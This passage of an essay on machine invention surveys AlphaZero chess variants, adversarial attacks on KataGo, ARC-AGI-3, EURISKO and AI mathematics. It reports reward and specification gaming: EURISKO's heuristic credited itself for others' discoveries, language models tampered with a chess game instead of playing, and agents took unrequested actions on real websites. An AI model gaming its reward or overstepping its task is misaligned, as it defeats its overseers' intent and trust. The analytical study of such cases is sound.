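Move 37 all but eliminates the copying view. It doubles the probability of "general" but nearly doubles that of "confined" too, so the odds of "general" to "confined" rise only from 0.25 to 0.264, as in the earlier calculation. A viewer who gave up the copying view in Seoul had good reason to take machine invention more seriously, but still had almost no reason to prefer it to confined search.

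More moves of the same kind would add little evidence. After seeing one such move from a strong program, we should expect others on either view, so the likelihood ratio for each later move is very close to 1. Multiplying the odds by 1.056 for each of a hundred surprising moves would raise the probability of "general" from 20% to 98%, but that would wrongly treat each move as independent evidence.

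A more useful test would require something that confined methods would rarely produce. If an invention outside the rules had a 30% chance under the general view and a 1% chance under the confined view, a single success would raise the probability of the general view from 20% to 88%. A failure would lower it only to 15%, because even general methods would usually fail.

It is hard to know whether the duller explanation makes the result unlikely. Halina describes a crow named Betty, who in a 2002 study had to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Another crow had flown off with the hooked wire, so Betty bent a straight one into a hook and used that. She had no previous experience with wire, and one of the researchers suggested that she might understand hooks in a way known only in humans. Researchers later found that bending tools is part of the natural behaviour of her species, which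 made Betty's hook much weaker evidence of insight.

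## What happens when the rules are changed or left open?

A good Go player can still play well on a smaller board or under different scoring rules. Changing the rules is therefore a natural way to test how much of a program's skill is specific to one game.

### The player and the method

AlphaGo would fail even a mild version of this test, because DeepMind built it for one board size and one scoring rule. Halina gives the examples of Tibetan Go, which awards extra points to a player who occupies all four corner points, and bangneki, a Korean variant in which the loser pays a fixed wager for every 10 points of the margin. A human player would quickly see that the corners are worth more in Tibetan Go, or that winning by 40 points is better than winning by one in bangneki. AlphaGo has no input for either change, so it would keep estimating its chance of winning ordinary Go.

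AlphaGo can't adapt to changed rules partly because of what DeepMind chose to train it on. David Wu, the developer of KataGo, trained that program on boards of many sizes and under several scoring rules, and its network receives the current rules as part of its input. A single KataGo network can therefore play many versions of Go that AlphaGo couldn't. But it can adapt only to the kinds of change that Wu included in training, and he didn't include a bonus for the corners.

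The training method is much more adaptable than the trained player. AlphaZero's method had already worked for Go, chess and shogi, and DeepMind then tried it on chess variants that almost nobody had played seriously.

### Nine kinds of chess

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues tested nine human-chosen changes to the rules of chess. They trained a new AlphaZero from scratch for each change, with the same settings every time. Each trained program then played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move.

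Three of the changes took options away. One banned castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns, and another banned it for only the first ten moves. A third stopped pawns from moving two squares at once. The other six gave players something new to do or a new way to win. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, reports how often AlphaZero used these options in the one-minute games.

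| Variant | What changes | Use in AlphaZero's games |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo | Pawns can advance two squares from anywhere | 94% of games |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns can also advance two squares from the row after their starting row | 83% of games |
| Pawn-back | Pawns can step back one square, but not behind their starting row | 97% of games |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns can step one square sideways | Every game, and 12% of all moves |
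| Self-capture | Players can capture their own pieces | 42% of games |
| Stalemate = win | Leaving the opponent unable to move, but not in check, wins instead of drawing | 31% of games that had a winner |

Frequent use does not prove that an option is valuable. AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly, and it sometimes captured its own queen for no purpose when it was already winning. Self-captures appeared in 52.5% of the one-second games but only 42% of the one-minute games, which suggests AlphaZero found fewer uses for them when it had more time to calculate.

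The estimated piece values are better evidence that the programs had adapted. Tomašev and colleagues calculated them by predicting the results of games from the pieces each side had. A knight was worth 3.05 pawns in ordinary chess, close to the 3 that beginners learn, but 2.25 in Torpedo chess and only 1.8 in Pawn-sideways chess. In Pawn-sideways chess, AlphaZero often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, a trade that ordinary players would usually consider bad. A program that used ordinary chess values in this game would avoid good trades.

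Some of the new strategy is easy to trace to the rule change. In one game of the variant where pawns move only one square at a time, Black puts a knight on a5. In ordinary chess, White could answer by advancing a pawn two squares to b4, attacking two knights at once. Here the pawn can't reach b4 in one move, so the knight is safe for the moment.

Other consequences are harder to predict. Tomašev and colleagues used the probabilities that AlphaZero's network gives to moves to estimate the number of plausible ways to play the first ten moves for each side. Limiting pawns to one square per move removes legal moves, but it raised the estimate from about 2.6 × 10^12 in ordinary chess to about 8.2 × 10^16. The slower pawns make it harder to attack early, so fewer openings are clearly bad.

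Kramnik, who studied the games for the project, thought some patterns in Pawn-sideways chess were "alien" to someone used to ordinary chess. Much of chess planning depends on permanent weaknesses, such as a pawn that no other pawn can ever protect, but these weaknesses stop being permanent when pawns can move sideways. In one game, Black sacrifices a knight near White's king and then moves a pawn sideways from f7 to e7. The pawn move opens a path towards the king and attacks a white knight.

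AlphaZero's method clearly found new strategies in these games. But novelty was easier to achieve here because experts had not already spent centuries searching these games for good plans. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of opponents made it hard to measure how strong each program was, and they assumed that such small rule changes would leave the strength about the same.

The researchers appear to have trained only one copy of AlphaZero for each variant. Four copies trained on ordinary chess differed in their preference for the Berlin Defence, so some preferences in the new games may also be accidents of a particular training run. In Pawn-back chess, for example, AlphaZero strongly favours the French Defence for Black, but a second copy might not.

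AlphaZero drew fewer games without castling, and the prediction that human players would too has had a small test. In the first tournament to ban castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner. This is only mild support, because human players are less accurate than AlphaZero and would draw less often than it does even with castling.

These results are consistent with the view that AlphaZero's methods work only within fixed rules. For each variant, people supplied a new fixed set of rules and its own evaluator, and training started again from scratch. However, the results show that the method's success in chess did not depend on the exact rules of the standard game.

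### Beating KataGo with bad moves

An opponent can also lead a program into unfamiliar positions without changing any rules. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. Both sides learn in ordinary self-play, but here KataGo stayed fixed while the attacker played it repeatedly. The attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict its replies.

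The attack that emerged is odd but legal. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save, and loses a huge number of stones at once.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that the attack won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that ran 4,096 simulations per move. The attack could still win when KataGo ran ten million, so longer search is not a complete defence. The attacker plays so badly in other respects that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers who developed the attack, a strong Go player, learned to carry it out without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs.

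KataGo's developer responded by training the program on positions that contained such rings. The trained version never lost to the original attacker, but when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against it, the attacker's win rate rose to 92%, using only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. They also found a new attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then take one back. The rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids.

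Tseng and colleagues tried two defences of their own. One alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows the results of ring attacks against each defence.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
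|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on example positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made the attacks harder to find and less reliable, but none stopped them completely. The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the exact win rates may not apply to the networks that people used in 2025 and 2026. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against a large enough variety of attacks. They could not generate that variety without a lot of computing power, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as defending against them.

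These defeats help show what the programs have learned. A human beginner knows that a group dies when it has no empty points next to it, and applies this to a ring as easily as to a line. KataGo's search also applies the capture rule perfectly, but only in the positions it reaches. To judge whether a group will survive, it relies on its network, which learned from games in which neither side was trying to build a ring like this. The network can therefore badly misjudge a shape that is rare in self-play, even if its judgement is superb on more typical positions.

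People have blind spots too, and backgammon experts had one about slotting for 30 years. But a person can learn to avoid the ring attack from a short explanation. KataGo trained on many examples and still lost to slightly different rings, even though people find the variants about equally easy to defend against, according to Tseng and colleagues. KataGo is superhuman against ordinary opponents, but that doesn't imply that it understands everything a good amateur does.

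The weakness also affects how much we should trust one program's evaluation of another's moves. The original attack worked to some extent against several other superhuman programs, including ones from different companies, so superhuman programs can misjudge the same positions. KataGo and AlphaGo might both have misjudged move 37, although that position doesn't resemble the shapes that fool these programs.

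The attacker deserves some credit as an inventor because it found a plan that Go players had apparently never used against these programs, and people then learned it. The plan works only against opponents with a particular weakness, though. The game tree determines whether a move wins against perfect play, but a plan that loses to amateurs can still be the best one against KataGo.

### Games that come without instructions

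AlphaZero received the rules of each chess variant before training. AI agents built on general-purpose language models now take a test, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), in which they have to work out the rules while playing. The test is a set of abstract, turn-based games introduced in March 2026.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes games in which an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and the actions it may take. Nobody tells it which cells form an object, what the actions do or what the goal is. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs on each level with the number needed by people who are also new to the game. An agent scores 100% if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline.

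The best verified score was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task, passes it information and manages its memory. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores for three models released later.

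| Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and compresses it when it gets too long. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) cites the gap between the two scores as a reason to credit the harness.

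The harness matters, but it can't explain the whole rise. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the same two kinds of help, retained reasoning and compression. Its best verified scores without them were 7.78% on the games that ARC Prize keeps back for testing and 13.33% on the public ones. Tripling even the higher score gives 40%, far below what GPT-6 Astra reached a few weeks later. Preserving a player's reasoning between moves also gives it no information about the game, and a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would do badly too.

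Other harnesses supply more than memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With this help, two Claude models together scored 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 scored 95.35%. In that case, people had worked out a good way to investigate an unknown game and given it to the model. (The scores also benefited from second attempts, since games that went badly had a rerun with a stronger model or setting, and the better result counted.)

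ARC Prize observed GPT-6 Astra doing something similar without such instructions. It turned what it saw into logical rules about how the game worked and developed its own shorthand for planning and tracking the position. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

AlphaGo could not adapt to a bonus for the corners, while these agents master a game they have never seen, without being given the rules, in about as many actions as a person needs. They have at least some of the general knowledge that Halina found missing in AlphaGo, but they did not get it from playing Go. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes explanations of many games, so their success is poor evidence that self-play on a single game would lead to the same flexibility.

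Working out hidden rules is also different from making new ones. People designed every game in the test, decided what counted as winning, and gave the agent a list of legal actions, so an agent that scores 100% has understood other people's inventions very quickly. The organisers seem to recognise this difference, since Faisal reports that their next test, planned for early 2027, will focus on tasks that need new ideas.

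### EURISKO's fleets

A long rulebook can leave gaps that its writers never noticed. As early as 1981, EURISKO, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, found some in one such rulebook. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discover things. It stored these heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so it could use them to modify one another. This made it an early attempt at what Wiggins later described, a program that searches through its own ways of searching.

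Lenat entered EURISKO in the national championship of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a naval wargame set in space. Each player designs a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits to fight the other players' fleets. Players choose the size, speed, armour and weapons of every ship, so there are far too many combinations to try them all. EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and used the results to change both the designs and its heuristics about design. It found, for example, that the best value for a feature was often just short of the most extreme one allowed.

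Most entrants brought a fairly small number of large, balanced warships. EURISKO's fleet had many small ships that hardly moved and carried large numbers of small weapons. It also included a tiny ship so agile that enemies could rarely hit it. The fleet won, although it looked absurd to experienced players.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 so that a fleet's agility mattered more. EURISKO responded by destroying its own damaged ships, which would have slowed the rest, and won again. The organisers then said they would end the tournament if it won a third time, and Lenat stopped entering.

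These fleets, like the tablecloth in the school exam, were legal but not what the rule writers had in mind. Still, EURISKO took only actions that the game provided for, submitting a legal fleet and giving legal orders.

It is hard to say how much the program contributed to the victory. Lenat reviewed its results after every 12 hours or so of running, removed heuristics he thought were bad, and encouraged those he liked. In *EURISKO: A Program That Learns New Heuristics and Domain Concepts* (1983), he put the credit at about 60% for himself and 40% for EURISKO, and added that neither could have won alone. Those percentages are not based on an experiment. To measure Lenat's contribution, someone would have had to run the program without his intervention and enter the fleet it produced.

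His paper also describes what could go wrong without supervision. EURISKO scored each heuristic's worth and raised the score when the heuristic helped discover something valuable. One new heuristic soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it looked for valuable discoveries made by other heuristics and added its own name to the list of discoverers. This trick was useless to him, and it was further from his intentions than the fleets were from those of the game's designers.

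The general ideas behind the fleets had human precedents. In the 1880s, the Jeune École, a group of French naval thinkers, argued that swarms of cheap torpedo boats could defeat expensive battleships. Navies have also long sunk their own crippled ships. As with AlphaZero's sacrifices, the discovery was that an old idea worked where experienced players had not expected it to.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI hide-and-seek experiment in which the agents were given no strategies to start from. Teams of one to three hiders played against teams of one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place so that the other team couldn't shift them. At each moment, the hiders scored a point if all of them were out of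 the seekers' sight and lost one if any of them could be seen, and the seekers' scores were the reverse. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move.

The agents trained against an opponent that kept improving, and they were rewarded only for the score, not for touching a box or a ramp. Their behaviour went through six stages.

| Stage | New behaviour | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
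| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders move boxes to build a shelter and lock them | After about 25 million games |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | About 75 million games later |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps away and lock them before the seekers can move | About 10 million games later |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter | After about 380 million games in total |
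| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building their shelter | Later still |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, because the seekers no longer had a ramp they could move and so seemed unable to get into a shelter. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders. This worked, though nobody had intended it, because the simulation let an agent holding a box move itself and the box together even when the agent wasn't standing on the ground.

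In other versions of the world, the agents found more faults in the simulated physics. Hiders learned to get rid of a ramp for good by pushing it through the outer wall at certain angles. Seekers learned to throw themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. When the researchers set no penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and kept running.

Riding a box resembles move 37 in that the seekers combined basic actions in a way experts had not considered. The designers had listed those actions in advance, just as the rules of Go list all the moves, and the simulation's physics fixed what every combination would do. But the rules of Go fully define what placing a stone does, whereas nobody had decided that seekers could ride boxes. That ability was a side effect of the code, and the people who wrote it learned about it from the agents. Riding a box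 is closer than move 37 to seeing that a box of tacks can be a shelf, because the useful action was missing from everyone's idea of what the object was for.

The way the agents found it is much less impressive. A child playing ten games of hide-and-seek a day would need more than 100,000 years to play 380 million. Over that many games, an agent can come across a useful move by chance, and training then makes the move more common. This process can produce strategies that surprise its designers without anything like the raven's apparent ability to work out a solution before trying it.

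Baker and colleagues also tested whether what agents learned in hide-and-seek carried over to other tasks. They retrained these agents on five new tests, which included remembering where objects were and building a shelter around a target. On three of the five, they did better than agents that started from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents had therefore learned a little that was useful beyond the original game, but they still needed further training for each test.

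### New ideas or familiar tricks?

More recent agents have gone outside their instructions without first playing hundreds of millions of practice games. *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025) found that language models told to beat a chess engine sometimes tampered with the game instead of trying to win by normal play. Anthropic reported in *Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use* (2026) that its agents had taken unrequested actions on real websites.

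These actions were outside the intended rules, but the ideas behind them are old. People moved chess pieces behind an opponent's back long before computers existed, and getting round restrictions is a very old human tactic. Language models have been trained on many descriptions of both. In the school exam analogy, these agents look more like the pupil who copies from a neighbour than the one who finds a new method.

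They may still have done one thing that invention requires and that makes the candle problem hard, which is to notice an option the instructions did not mention. An agent does this when it realises it can change a game's record instead of playing better. AlphaGo could not have done this, because it could choose only legal moves. Using a known trick in a new setting can therefore be evidence that an agent sees beyond a given list of actions, even if it is poor evidence that the agent can think of something no person has.

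The hide-and-seek agents had read nothing, so they can't have copied box surfing from people, and their designers had never thought of it. But they needed an immense number of attempts and a fault in the game's physics to discover it. A language model that came up with an equally unexpected tactic in its first few tries would be much stronger evidence of inventiveness, provided nobody could find the same tactic in its training text.

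## Have these methods produced new ideas outside games?

DeepMind first applied AlphaZero's method to mathematics with AlphaTensor, announced in 2022, which treats the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a game. Each move in the game stands for one step of a calculation.

### Multiplying matrices, move by move

Call the numbers in one 2-by-2 matrix a and b (top row) and c and d (bottom row), and the numbers in another e and f, then g and h. Their product is a third 2-by-2 matrix:

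| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | ae + bg | af + bh |
| Bottom | ce + dg | cf + dh |

The school method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, though it needs more additions. This saves work on large matrices, because the entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them.

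AlphaTensor's game starts from a table with 64 cells, one for each way of choosing a number from the first matrix, a number from the second, and a position in the answer. A cell holds 1 if the product of those two numbers is part of the sum in that position, and 0 otherwise. The cell for a, e and top left, for example, is one of the eight that hold 1.

On each move, the player chooses a weight for each of the eight letters and each of the four positions. The player then multiplies the three weights for each cell and subtracts the result from that cell. The game ends when every cell is zero, and the aim is to finish in as few moves as possible.

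Each move corresponds to one multiplication. The weights on the letters determine which two sums to multiply, such as (a + d) and (e + h), and the weights on the positions determine where to add the result. If the moves together remove exactly what was in the table, the multiplications give exactly the right answer. Here is Strassen's method as a game.

| Move | Multiplication | Where the result goes | Non-zero cells left |
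|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 8 |
| 1 | (a + d)(e + h) | Add to top left and bottom right | 12 |
| 2 | (c + d)e | Add to bottom left, subtract from bottom right | 12 |
| 3 | a(f − h) | Add to top right and bottom right | 12 |
| 4 | d(g − e) | Add to top left and bottom left | 10 |
| 5 | (a + b)h | Add to top right, subtract from top left | 8 |
| 6 | (c − a)(e + f) | Add to bottom right | 4 |
| 7 | (b − d)(g + h) | Add to top left | 0 |

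The school method clears one cell per move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's opening move clears two of the 1s but puts −1 into six empty cells, and after five moves the table is no emptier than at the start. Any of Strassen's seven moves would make the table fuller if played first. A player who judged moves by visible progress would therefore reject all of them, much as professionals rejected the shoulder hit on the fifth line.

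AlphaTensor used a neural network and Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero did, and lost a point for every move. It learned from its own games and from artificial puzzles, made by adding random moves together, that it had to take apart again. It rediscovered Strassen's algorithm without having any human algorithms to copy. For 4-by-4 matrices, each move sets 48 weights, which must be whole numbers from −2 to 2, so there are more than 10^33 possible moves per turn, compared with about 250 in Go.

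Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications by the school method. Strassen's method, used once on blocks and again inside each block, takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaTensor then reduced the number to 47, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 (Dumas and Pernet, 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*). Such arithmetic suits some calculations with bits but not ordinary numbers.

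A win in AlphaTensor's game is useful outside the game, unlike a win at Go. Otherwise, AlphaTensor was in the same position as AlphaGo. People had found a way to state the problem as a table, and they fixed the legal moves and the evaluator before the program started.

### From 49 to 48

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, lowered the count for ordinary numbers too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it works. The system keeps a population of computer programs, each encoding a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats.

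AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers (which involve the square root of −1). Dumas and Pernet then found a symmetry that turned this into a version with only ordinary fractions. A follow-up paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026), reduced the rounding errors. It also mentions that someone else had already announced a similar result, in a form that requires complex numbers.

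AlphaTensor could not have found either version, however long it searched, because its weights were whole numbers and these methods need fractions or complex numbers. AlphaEvolve was not restricted to whole numbers, because it could write any program that the evaluator would accept.

Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "Move 37 moment", but the gain is small. For 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, using the new method at all six levels of recursion takes about 12% fewer multiplications than using Strassen's. Methods that are, in theory, much better for very large matrices already existed, and OpenAI improved on those too in October 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI's method multiplies n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, down from about n^2.37, and uses a completely different approach.

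In a wider test, mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36, and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The system's advantage was that it could work in many areas.

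People also did a lot of the work. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, the user writes a description of the problem and supplies a simple program to start from. The experts then spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and working out which scoring would lead to valid solutions. Go players never have to do this, because the rules of the game already determine who wins.

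More recent systems need less preparation. Mathematicians look for elliptic curves of high rank, which roughly means curves whose points with fractional coordinates come from many independent starting points. They took more than 18 years to raise the record from rank 28 to rank 29. Bischoff reports in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that in September 2026 Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell used Anthropic's language model Claude to find curves of rank at least 30 and at least 31 within a few days. Both know the field well, but their prompt was fairly simple.

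### Proofs as positions

To find a proof, a system has to construct an argument. A computer can check every step of that argument too, if a person or program writes it in Lean, a programming language for precise proofs.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. The position consists of the assumptions (x and y are even) and the goal still to be proved (x + y is even). One legal step rewrites x as 2m and another rewrites y as 2n, where m and n are whole numbers. The prover must then supply a whole number that gives x + y when doubled. It may propose anything, and m + n works. Lean confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), which completes the proof.

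DeepMind's AlphaProof treats proof as a game of this kind. Hassabis describes it as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, because it combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and method of learning from success. The language model proposes steps, the search explores where they lead, and the proofs that pass the checker become training data. In 2024, AlphaProof and another system, AlphaGeometry 2, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. People had translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof.

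This showed that AlphaGo's methods could find proofs, but it was weak evidence of new ideas, because the people who set Olympiad problems already have solutions to them. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous unsolved problems.

### Fluids that reach infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the speed at some point in the fluid becomes infinite. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents proved that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

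Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours. The agents sent each other almost 5 million messages in all, and another model took 17 hours to put the proof into Lean. An OpenAI researcher estimated that the computing cost several million dollars.

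The strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Most researchers were using computer simulations to look for blowups, but Martínez-Zoroa developed a method that needed no computer. It combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, into a new solution that blows up. The force on each layer was smooth, but the combined force was not, so the result fell short of what the prize required. OpenAI's agents found a series of layers whose combined force stayed smooth.

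Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The remaining step may have been smaller than one would expect for a prize problem. In *Finite-time blowup*, a post on the blog Quomodocumque, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg describes closely related results that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had obtained with the help of AI, using ideas from the same two mathematicians. Ellenberg reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought their method did not seem far, in principle, from a blowup for Navier–Stokes.

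OpenAI acknowledges that rumours of Alpöge and Buckmaster's progress prompted its attempt, and Buckmaster has suggested that the company may also have benefited from their unpublished work. Even a rumour is useful, because a team can learn from it which problem is ready to be solved. On this evidence, the agents completed a new idea that people had supplied, which was still a considerable achievement because its inventors had not managed to complete it.

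### A code that nobody recognised

In October, OpenAI released solutions to 377 open questions. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that an internal model wrote all 722 papers and that a person edited only one. Lean had checked about half the results by then. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The model failed on most of the roughly 4,000 problems it tried, but that is little reason to doubt its ability, because human mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they attempt.

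One of the solutions proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is hard to find even a slightly better approximate answer than standard methods give. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a redundant way of writing down information so that a few spot checks will reveal errors. Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for most of her career, and her husband, Aaronson, published her first reactions. She said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a strange recursive construction, and that the code was neither of the two that experts would have expected.

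Moshkovitz also found the paper horribly written, and she still suspects that a proof with a more natural code exists. She wrote her messages on the night of the release, so she may revise her opinion. But she knows the existing codes as well as anyone, so her reaction is comparable to Fan Hui's when he saw move 37. Hers is better evidence of invention, because move 37 was a shoulder hit, a known technique played in an unusual place, whereas she did not recognise the code at all.

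Another expert, Yuen, had a more measured reaction in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, which discusses a proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016. He writes that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his strategy. A month earlier, he had tried the problem on one of OpenAI's public models without much progress.

Many of the AI results seem closer to Yuen's description. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says that combining ideas from different areas of mathematics is one of these models' most striking strengths. In Boden's scheme, this is also a form of creativity, called combinational creativity.

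### Solving logic puzzles faster than seemed possible

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any set of n yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the choices, such as "yes to the first, or no to the fourth, or yes to the ninth". Trying every set takes 2^n attempts. Cleverer methods need fewer, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Computer scientists had used this assumption since 1999 to show that many other problems are hard.

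AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Its main factor is

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

where O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c. It shrinks extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant and use logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.97 for a million choices and still 0.13 for 2^10,000 of them.

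The algorithm has no practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 choices and conditions, more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds that it brings nothing new for other famous hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. The hypothesis is still false, because it was a claim about all sufficiently large puzzles.

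Anthropic's paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (roughly ten million words) in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. "No human input" can only refer to the search itself, because people had posed the question and written the mathematics the model learned from, and the paper lists 92 references.

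Fortnow reports that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a simpler proof within days. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an elementary proof in 18 pages. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes Mazor and Pass as saying that the main ideas behind their constructions were their own and that ChatGPT was invaluable for exploring definitions and approaches.

Experts could therefore understand the discovery soon after seeing it and reach the same conclusion by an elementary route. This makes it look more like move 37 than like mathematics alien to humans. People had the necessary tools but had not found a way to combine them, perhaps because so many had come to rely on the hypothesis. Two companies' systems independently found an algorithm at almost the same time, which also suggests that it was within reach of a capable system.

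### Seventeen million lines about prime numbers

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. It implies that the prime numbers stay close to their expected distribution. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but, drawing on decades of human research, had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a full proof that he had found with Claude.

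Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as about 17 million lines of Lean. Yates (2026) writes in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that by the next day the proof had passed the checks of the organisations behind Lean, and that other mathematicians had run it independently with several different checking programs. The checks also confirmed that the code states the real hypothesis and doesn't change a definition. Alpöge published no readable version. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first gave the length of the written proof as 250,000 pages, then said that this was a joke and that it was 60,000.

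It is unclear how much of the proof is Alpöge's. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which implies that he contributed more earlier on. It also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Kelly would deny that there is a proof in this situation.

Yates thinks this proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be mathematics' move 37, but the comparison fails in one respect. Move 37 surprised people because they could see it and had thought that kind of move was bad. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so any surprise must lie in how the proof reaches it, and nobody has followed the whole proof. It might contain a profound new idea or an enormous number of ordinary steps. Until someone finds out, the proof is strong evidence of mathematical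 power but much weaker evidence of conceptual invention.

### Is a formal proof just a long game?

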